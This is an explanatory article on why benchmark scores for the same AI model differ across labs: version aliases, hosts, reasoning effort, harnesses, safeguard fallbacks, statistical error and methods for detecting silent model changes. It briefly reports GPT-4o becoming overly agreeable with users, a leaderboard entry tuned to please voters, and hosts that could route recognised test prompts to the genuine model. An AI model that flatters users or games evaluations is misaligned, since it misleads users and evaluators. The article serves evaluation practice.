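# Comparing AI capabilities across labs when model names and product systems vary

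## What is being compared: models, setups and products

A benchmark is a set of questions or problems, called tasks, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do, and a model's pass rate is the share of tasks it gets right. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's pass rates with those of its rivals, and customers, journalists and governments read that table as a ranking. The model is a trained network defined by its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The pass rate depends on these weights, but also on how the testers run the network on a server, give it the tasks, limit its working time and mark its answers.

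GPQA-Diamond, a well-known example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), domain experts wrote a pool of 448 questions, and the Diamond set keeps only those that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

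The simplest comparison tests a bare model. The tester sends a multiple-choice question, the model replies, and a program checks which letter it chose. Nearly all early testing worked this way, though the prompts changed along with the models, as Lambert recounts in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. Language models that have had only their first stage of training can only continue a text, so testers put three to eight or more solved examples before each question. Often they compared the probabilities the model gave to each option instead of asking for a written answer. Chat models could take a question directly. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, came next and did so well on the old tests that researchers moved to harder ones, such as GPQA-Diamond.

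Many of today's leading benchmarks test models on whole tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix a reported bug in a real Python program. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. To do this work, the model needs a harness (often called a scaffold), which is software that gives it context, tools, retries and a stopping rule. Anthropic points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that a model may finish a long task with a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, even if it never finishes that task with a simpler harness.

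### The choices behind one score

Suppose a lab releases a model called Heron and reports that it solves 150 of the 200 tasks in a coding benchmark, or 75%. A rival lab then tests Heron for its own release table. Heron's score depends on six choices, and the rival makes each of them a little differently. The model and the losses below are invented. In real comparisons, such differences can raise or lower the score and partly cancel out.

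1. Model version. "Heron" turns out to be an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version, and the provider has done so since the launch. The newer version solves 148 tasks. The rival could have asked for a snapshot, an identifier meant to refer to one fixed version.

2. Host, the company or server that runs the model. The rival rents Heron from a cloud company whose servers cut off very long answers, and four more tasks fail, which leaves 144. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared hosts for several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found score differences for every one.

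3. Reasoning effort and token budget. Heron's maker ran it at the highest effort setting. The rival chose the next one down and halved the token budget, the most text that the model may read and write on a task. Heron now solves 136.

4. Harness and tools. The maker used its own coding product. The rival uses a plain harness that cannot condense a long session, so Heron loses track of the longest tasks and solves 126. Epoch AI reports that for one real model a change of harness moved the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 15%.

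5. Task set and test machine. Ten tasks will not start on the rival's computers, and it leaves them out. Heron would have solved six of the ten, so the count is now 120 of 190, or 63%. Something similar has happened in practice: OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

6. Scoring. The maker gave Heron two attempts at each task and counted a success if either one passed, a measure that testers write as pass@2. The rival allows one attempt. That removes six more tasks and leaves 114 of 190.

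The two labs therefore report 75% and 60% for the same model name, and neither has misreported its result. The size of each loss depends on the rest of the setup. A larger token budget, for example, helps more in a harness that can use it, so we can't attribute exactly ten lost tasks to the harness alone.

Such differences arise even in simple tests. Epoch AI looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found that they worded the instructions differently and used default temperatures (the setting for randomness in a model's choice of words) of 0, 0.5 and 1. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, published *Automated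 Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that asks testers to record most of the items listed above: the model version, host, prompts, reasoning effort, safeguards and scoring method.

### Three readings of the same number

Readers can interpret Heron's 75% in three ways. As a property of the model, it is a kind of forecast that the same weights should keep their rank against other models wherever somebody runs them. It can also be a property of the product, meaning the whole system that a customer buys, with its harness, tools, settings and safeguards. The most modest reading is that 75% is the best result anybody has so far obtained on this benchmark with any setup. The score is then only a lower bound, since a better setup may raise it next month, and a rival's lower score may come from a setup that nobody tuned.

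These readings diverged in June 2026, when Anthropic released one network under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. In Fable 5, separate classifiers watch for requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of technical work at a computer's command line, a table in R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Fable 5. Because the weights are identical, the 3.7-point gap comes from the tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over partway.

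The 88.0 figure is the right one for the record and the better guide to the weights, while 84.3 is the right one for a member of the public who wants to know what the product will do. The same table lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4 "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding harness. Anthropic's lead is therefore 4.6 points using 88.0 and 0.9 using 84.3, and both leads include whatever the harnesses contributed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score from that test is poor evidence about Fable's own weights, though it may describe the product quite well.

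Release tables label their columns with model names, and usually lead readers to think about the model and the record rather than the product. Anthropic introduced its June table as a comparison of the models' capabilities and described Fable 5 as state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks. The release page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* makes claims of all three kinds. It calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", which is a claim about the model, and reports a 98% score on a set of very hard mathematics problems, which is a record. Its claim about the product is that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finish 1.9 times faster. Customers will see this speed-up, but it can't all be credited to the model's weights because the figure combines the new model with an updated Codex harness.

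Some publishers include more of the setup in the label. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists the current version of Fable as "Max, Default Fallback", which names the effort setting and the safeguard arrangement. Footnotes can also disclose the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats OpenAI's note that Fable's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks in which a fallback model took part. The totals don't show whether including those tasks would have widened or narrowed the gap.

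### Chance, and how to reduce it

Leading models often have similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 on one widely cited index. When the gap is that small, chance matters even if the two setups are identical. A model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and a different set of equally good questions could have produced different scores. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

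The standard error measures how far a pass rate typically strays, through chance alone, from the rate the model would reach on an endless supply of similar questions. With p for the pass rate and n for the number of questions, it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 74% to 86%. The gap between two such scores has a larger standard error, 4.0 points, because both scores are uncertain. The gap therefore has to reach nearly 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a gap of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

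Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. This range isn't good evidence that the prompt matters, because with 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much.

The formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance across that pool "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy". For someone who cares only about the fixed list, the simple formula overstates the error because it includes the luck of which questions were picked. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the fixed list without differing reliably on science questions in general. Even on the fixed list, scores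 vary between runs. Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA when his team tested 14 models three times each, and as a working rule he treats a gap of about one point between two press releases as noise.

Testers can measure the gap between two models more precisely, without writing more questions, by comparing their results question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. The ten-point gap means more if both students took the same exam. The same questions also tend to be hard for different models, so comparing results on each question can remove much of the luck the models share. In the notation of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the variance of the gap is (Var(A)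 + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)) / n. The covariance term measures how far the two models succeed and fail together, and a comparison of two separate totals leaves it out.

Suppose model A answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 164, a gap of 3.0 points. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of the gap is 3.9 points. If the results for each question show that the models disagree on 20 questions, with B right on 13 and A on 7, the standard error drops to 2.2 points, and the gap could still easily be due to luck. The same totals could also arise if B got everything right that A did, plus six more. The standard error would then be only 1.2 points, and luck would be a poor explanation.

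Pairing works best when models also answer each question repeatedly. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance without either technique, by 8 with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers. Miller uses a stricter standard, the true gap that a test would detect four times out of five. In an example with 198 questions and paired results, that gap is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. So even a careful test the size of GPQA-Diamond can miss differences that would look like a clear lead in a release table.

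Error bars, when published, are often too narrow. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. When Miller allowed for this on a reading test called DROP, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical testing pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

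A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question, so a reader who has only the two total scores cannot make one. Standard errors also don't account for the six choices behind Heron's two scores. On a benchmark of 20,000 tasks, the standard error on Heron's 75% would fall to about 0.3 points, but a rival that made the same choices could still report 60%.

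## Model names, versions and the servers that run them

The score of Heron, an invented model, fell by two tasks when its alias moved to a newer version, and by four more when another company's servers ran it. A table that lists only "Heron" hides both drops. Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know which weights and which host produced each one, but outsiders can often find out only part of this.

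### What a name refers to

AI companies name their models at several levels. A family name such as Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 covers a product line. Many families come in size tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus (the largest and most expensive), Sonnet, and Haiku (the smallest and cheapest). Version numbers separate generations, and the word "preview" usually marks an early or limited release. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before Mythos 5. Some leaderboards list a model separately for each reasoning effort setting, so two rows can describe the same weights.

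A program reaches a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), and every request includes a model identifier. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, which refers to a fixed version, while gpt-5 is an alias, which can be redirected to a newer one. Aliases are convenient because an application gets each new version without a code change, but they make old test results hard to interpret. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) quotes Google's statement that its auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model" and Anthropic's that its aliases "update over time".

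The form of a model identifier doesn't reveal whether it refers to a fixed version. OpenAI puts dates in its snapshot names. Anthropic stopped doing so with the Claude 4.6 generation, but its newer identifiers still refer to fixed versions. A tester has to look up each provider's rules.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months it pointed to ten documented releases in turn. A score for "deepseek-chat" from mid-2024 and one from late 2025 therefore belong to different models. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its public release notes, so a reader who knows the date of a test can work out which version was tested. If a provider publishes no such record, the date isn't enough to identify the version.

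Even a family name that seems specific can cover models that behave differently. *Version Drift* describes a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including mathematics, programming and medical exam questions. They found substantial differences between the two dates, so GPT-4 had no single score even within that year.

Providers can also change a system's behaviour without announcing a new version. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the label GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know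 whether their findings still applied. A provider can also change a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received Grok with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before each conversation. xAI, which makes Grok, attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

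### One model under two names

In the reverse of the deepseek-chat case, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are two names for one model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the November releases as the same underlying model, like the June pair. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it.

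The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives an idea of how much such a difference can matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair calls them "two configurations" of one model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Anthropic attributes the gap in a footnote to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

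paddo calls the gap between the two scores real, but the standard errors, about two points for each score, make this less certain. If the scores were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points and would need to reach 5.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A paired comparison, task by task, might well settle the question. Anthropic has the result for each task and knows where its safeguards were triggered, so the footnote is better evidence than the two totals.

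A Fable score can't be estimated by applying a fixed reduction to a Mythos score, because the safeguards intervene far more often on some kinds of work than on others. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the older Opus 4.8. In September, when an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan sent Fable 5.1 a series of hostile coding requests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of them. Fable's score also depends on how interventions are scored. On the OSWorld and AutomationBench benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for each task in which the safeguards intervened, so the fallback model could not earn points on those tasks.

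### Chat products that choose a model for the user

Fable's fallback is one example of routing, in which a product selects the model for a request. Routing can also save time and money. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent easier messages to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Users saw one name, but OpenAI discussed the models separately in its safety report for the launch, as gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking.

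Anthropic said in June that it would tell Fable users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead, a notice that covers one kind of routing. Seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample run both an API and a public chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using at a given time. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer change log. Abraham and Bucknall couldn't study routing directly because no provider revealed the chosen route in its API responses.

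Benchmark scores usually come from the API, where the tester picks the model and its settings. A chatbot may use another version of the model, a different system prompt or stricter filters, so the API score may not reflect the performance a chatbot subscriber gets, even when the API model and the chatbot share a family name.

### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

A 2025 leaderboard dispute involved two sets of weights that the public took for one model. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April and advertised a second-place result on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the public could download only the ordinary version.

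The entry's full identifier included "Experimental", and Meta mentioned the special tuning in small print, but most readers saw only "Llama 4 Maverick" and a high rank. After complaints, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please voters. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it first appeared in 32nd place. LMArena also announced policy changes to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

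The high rank was valid for the experimental version, but it was weak evidence of how well the weights available to developers would perform. A snapshot identifier beside the headline score would have shown that it came from a different version.

### Tying a score to a version

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well outsiders can make this connection today. Their Silent Updates scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It assesses them on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations and related topics. It also assesses seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, on a separate list of four questions. The researchers relied on public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access.

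| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Identifiers that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that developers can select | 5 |
| A central list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to tie an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

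OpenAI had the highest total, 23 of 37 points, and Meta the lowest, with 8. The last row matters more than these totals for comparing capabilities, because even if a provider publishes a long report and a precise identifier, an outsider still has to trust that both refer to the same model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't state which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to specifying the version tested. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot, but some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

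One person scored the whole card. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported each score and whether the rater had treated similar evidence alike. Nobody else scored the card independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would disagree. The paper's figures also conflict at least once, giving the number of providers that document behaviour changes version by version as both three and four. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each one. A zero means only that they found no public evidence, not that a provider swapped models or lacks internal records. The card covers safety reports, but a capability score published under the same family name has the same weakness.

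A field called system_fingerprint might have helped. OpenAI attached it to responses from one of its older APIs to identify the server configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis tested it from March to May 2026 by repeatedly sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, with identical settings and from a single account. They collected 69,600 fingerprints. If a snapshot always ran on the same configuration, its fingerprint should have stayed the same. The steadiest snapshot returned 37 different values, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. The most common value never made up more than 18.8% of the responses for any name.

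The fingerprints did show which snapshots the aliases pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprint values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the May or November 2024 snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation. However, the field is of little use for testing whether a model has changed. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the values mean, and a new one may reflect different hardware or software running the same weights. The company now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

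Better identifiers are technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so any change to the files produces a new code. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the host still offers the same version.

### The same weights on different hosts

Open-weight models avoid part of this problem, since anyone can check the downloaded files. But most people don't run the large ones themselves, and dozens of companies compete to host them. To measure how much the choice of host matters, Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on gpt-oss-120B at three effort levels, GLM-4.6, one Qwen3 model and two versions of Kimi K2. For each model, it changed only the host and averaged the scores from four runs.

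The gaps between hosts were larger for some models than for others, and chance alone would produce some spread. Lambert measured a standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs on GPQA. If the variation here is roughly similar, an average of four runs would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and two hosts would have to differ by about two points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI also found specific faults in the responses, so its evidence doesn't rest only on the scores.

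- Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time. These rate limits affected GLM-4.6 in particular.
- Some returned empty or unfinished answers even though the model had not reached its output limit.
- Others cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. A reasoning model may need tens of thousands of tokens before it gives its answer, so a low limit can remove the answer altogether.
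- For gpt-oss, Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The model scored the same at all three levels.

A few requests also ran past a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.

Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. This is a reasonable way to judge a host, since a customer also gets nothing from a failed request, but a poor way to judge the weights. For its regular published scores, Epoch AI normally clears up such errors first. However, the experiment understates the problem in another respect, because Epoch AI left out hosts whose token limits were too low for gpt-oss-120B, which needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond.

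Hosts did noticeably worse with the then-new GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. Bugs are common in the first days after a release, when demand for independent scores is highest, and hosts fix them over time. A new open-weight model may therefore look weaker than an older rival only because hosts have had less practice running it.

The developer's own API is an obvious reference point, but Epoch AI notes that these APIs often have weaker data-security guarantees than other hosts, a drawback for testers with secret questions. Those testers can instead download the weights and run the model on their own machines, as US government evaluators have done with Chinese models. They then become responsible for the same settings and bugs that an outside host would have to manage.

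Closed models also have more than one host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure runs OpenAI's GPT-5 models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't use. Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September. For those 143 days, a tester could still try to repeat an old result, but only on a different host.

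### Request formats and number precision

The format of a request can change a model's score even when the host and weights stay the same. Many hosts accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format because it lets customers switch models without rewriting their software, but some models work better with their developer's own format. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses format.

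The Chinese company MiniMax reported a far larger effect, a 23-point difference between its own format and the common Chat Completions format on tau-bench. In that benchmark, the model acts as a customer-service agent while a second model plays the customer. A likely cause is that Chat Completions discarded the model's earlier reasoning between steps. MiniMax had an interest in promoting its format, and the figure applies to one model on one benchmark. Still, a tester who used Chat Completions for every model, thinking it fairest, could have scored MiniMax's model far below its real level.

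Hosts may also quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 120 at 8 bits and 60 at 4 bits. The smaller versions need fewer chips and often run faster, so hosts save money. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. The effect on a benchmark depends on the model, the quantisation method and the length of the task, so there is no sound basis for a general correction to "8-bit" scores.

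Precision would be easy to report, but of the seven hosts on the Silent Updates scorecard, only Together AI stated it for each model. It listed gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. OpenAI released most of the model's weights in that format, so a low number of bits doesn't always mean that the host reduced the model's precision. Groq offered the same model without disclosing the precision. Hosts also run models with different software and divide the work among chips in different ways. Epoch AI describes the effect of the latter as measurable but small.

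### How outsiders test which model is answering

Since providers disclose so little, researchers have developed ways to identify a model from its responses. The simplest is to ask it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models and compressed versions of them questions such as "Who are you?", 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer. When asked about their size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also mislead the questioner with one line in the system prompt. When that line said they were Meta's Llama, other companies' models often identified themselves as Llama.

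**Fingerprint queries** identify a model by its answers instead of its stated name. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to many known models and trains a program to recognize each model's patterns of answers. The tester then sends the same prompts to the unknown service and looks for the closest match. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a system that needs only eight prompts to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy.

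LLMmap works well for detecting whether a host has replaced one company's model with another's. It works much less well for telling apart versions of the same model, and its prompts were deliberately chosen so that small changes to a model wouldn't affect the answers. Cai and colleagues tried a related approach, training programs on 10,000 text samples from each version to separate full-precision models from 8-bit ones. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same method to reach about 98% accuracy on texts from different models, and about 80% on texts from larger and smaller models in one series.

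**Comparing output distributions** makes fuller use of randomness. A model that samples its words will give various answers to the same prompt, and two copies of it should give them in similar proportions. The tester collects many short answers from a trusted copy, P, and from the service under test, Q, and counts how many tokens match at the same position in each pair of answers. The test then calculates

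average match within P + average match within Q − 2 × average match between P and Q

Suppose two 50-token answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, but an answer from P and one from Q match in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Identical models should give a result near zero. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If random groups almost never reach 6, the two sources probably differ.

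The method needs a trusted copy, which outsiders can't get for a closed model. They can compare a closed model's answers with its earlier ones, but that would reveal only that the model had changed, not which version was right. The method also misses small differences. With smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that it caught 8-bit replacements less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which was the false-alarm rate they had allowed. It did better with 70-billion-weight models, but a host could escape detection by using the 8-bit version for only a fifth of requests. The method can also raise false alarms, because two honest hosts running the same model with different software can produce noticeably different distributions.

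**Tracking token probabilities** looks at the numbers behind the words. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues use this in a very cheap test:

1. Send a prompt that consists of the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
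3. Repeat the request, for example ten times, because the values vary slightly even when nothing has changed.
4. Do the same at a later date, and average the values for each token in each period.
5. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the signs, and average these differences.
6. Shuffle the responses from both periods, as in the previous test, to see how often chance would produce so large a result.

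If there were only two tokens, and one's average moved from −0.40 to −0.55 and the other's from −1.60 to −1.35, the differences would be 0.15 and 0.25, and the result would be their mean, 0.20. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles gave a result of 0.20 or more, the tester would have good evidence of a change.

To check the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each test by how reliably it ranked altered models above unaltered ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities scored 0.915, and using them for hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332, while comparing output distributions scored 0.670 and would cost $146. The token-probability method could detect as little as one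 step of extra training, but all three methods were poor at detecting training with LoRA, a lighter technique that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

The researchers then monitored 189 model listings from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody outside the companies knows how many were real. Lambda and Nebius declined to give the researchers details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The researchers saw no change in 19 OpenAI listings, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which returned 129 different fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis the following spring. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that most changes in OpenAI's server configuration have little effect on the model's output.

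The main obstacle to using the test is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the working listings on OpenRouter returned them, and Anthropic's API didn't offer them when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025. The test also can't distinguish new weights from new server software. One of the 37 alerts probably came from a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text, which wouldn't affect how well the model solves problems. After an alert, testers can find out whether the change matters only by running the benchmark again.

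A dishonest host can defeat any of these tests if it recognises the prompts, by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. This would be easy with public benchmarks, because anyone can see the questions. Testers can make their requests look like ordinary traffic and keep changing the prompts, but a host that learns their methods can adapt.

Stronger proof requires the provider's help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system in which a protected area of the server's hardware records which weights and software it has loaded and signs every answer with a matching key. Outsiders could check the signature without seeing the weights. The provider would have to install suitable hardware and manage the keys, and outsiders would still have to trust the provider to set up the system honestly.

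## Reasoning settings, token budgets and cost

A tester who knows exactly which model weights are running must still decide how much computation to allow by choosing an effort setting, a token limit and the number of attempts. All three affect both the score and the cost of the test. Reasoning models often solve more problems when they write out more intermediate steps.

### Effort labels

OpenAI's developer guide lists seven values for reasoning effort: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Many models support only some of them; GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't support none or minimal. Anthropic's *Effort* page for Claude lists five, from low to max, and describes effort as a "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects how long a model tends to keep working, but the number of tokens it uses still depends on the problem.

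Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ties a label to a fixed amount of computation, so "high" on a Claude model is not equivalent to "high" on a GPT model. Labels aren't comparable across one company's models either. Anthropic calibrated Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's, and it reports that Fable 5 at lower settings often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. The scales also have different top settings. OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept only low, medium and high, according to Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models. Fable 5.2 has two levels above high.

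Leaving every model at its default doesn't make the comparison equal either. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium and Fable 5.2 to high, while the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 default to max on Tinfoil's servers. Defaults also change between versions. Opus 5 defaults to high but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a tester who upgrades without specifying a level may underestimate the improvement.

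Many testers therefore choose a high setting for each model and report which one they used. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol at max (59 points), Claude Opus 4.8 at max (56), Grok 4.5 at high (54) and Muse Spark 1.1 at xhigh (51). Mixing settings is reasonable if each is the highest the model offers, but the models may have done very different amounts of reasoning. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also controlled the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's models at xhigh and OpenAI's at high, but allowed both the same 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

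Leaderboards that list effort levels separately can rank the same model both above and below a competitor. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart from Artificial Analysis on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 at max effort. Kimi K3 appears twice on the chart, with its low-effort entry scoring about the same as DeepSeek's model or lower and its other entry scoring higher. Any comparison of the two models therefore needs to specify the effort setting.

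More effort doesn't always produce a better score. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 has most of its capability at high effort, and that max effort often adds only a little while taking longer and costing more. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents organise scattered information into hierarchies, found no gain from high effort for GPT-5.6 Terra. High effort used 12% more tokens and changed the average score by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7.

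A higher reasoning setting can lower a score if the tester forgets to raise the output limit, because reasoning tokens count towards that limit and the answer may be cut off. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives each reasoning model the largest output its developer allows. This prevents cut-off answers, but the limits differ between models.

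### Prompts and temperature

On simple tests, prompt wording and temperature usually matter less than reasoning effort. In Epoch AI's gpt-oss runs, for example, which used high reasoning effort, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could easily have been chance. Epoch AI notes that prompts mattered more before reasoning models.

Settings may account for a 10-point gap between two scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch AI averaged 16 runs and got 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings, but often can't identify which setting is responsible because the publishers of scores leave out the prompt and temperature.

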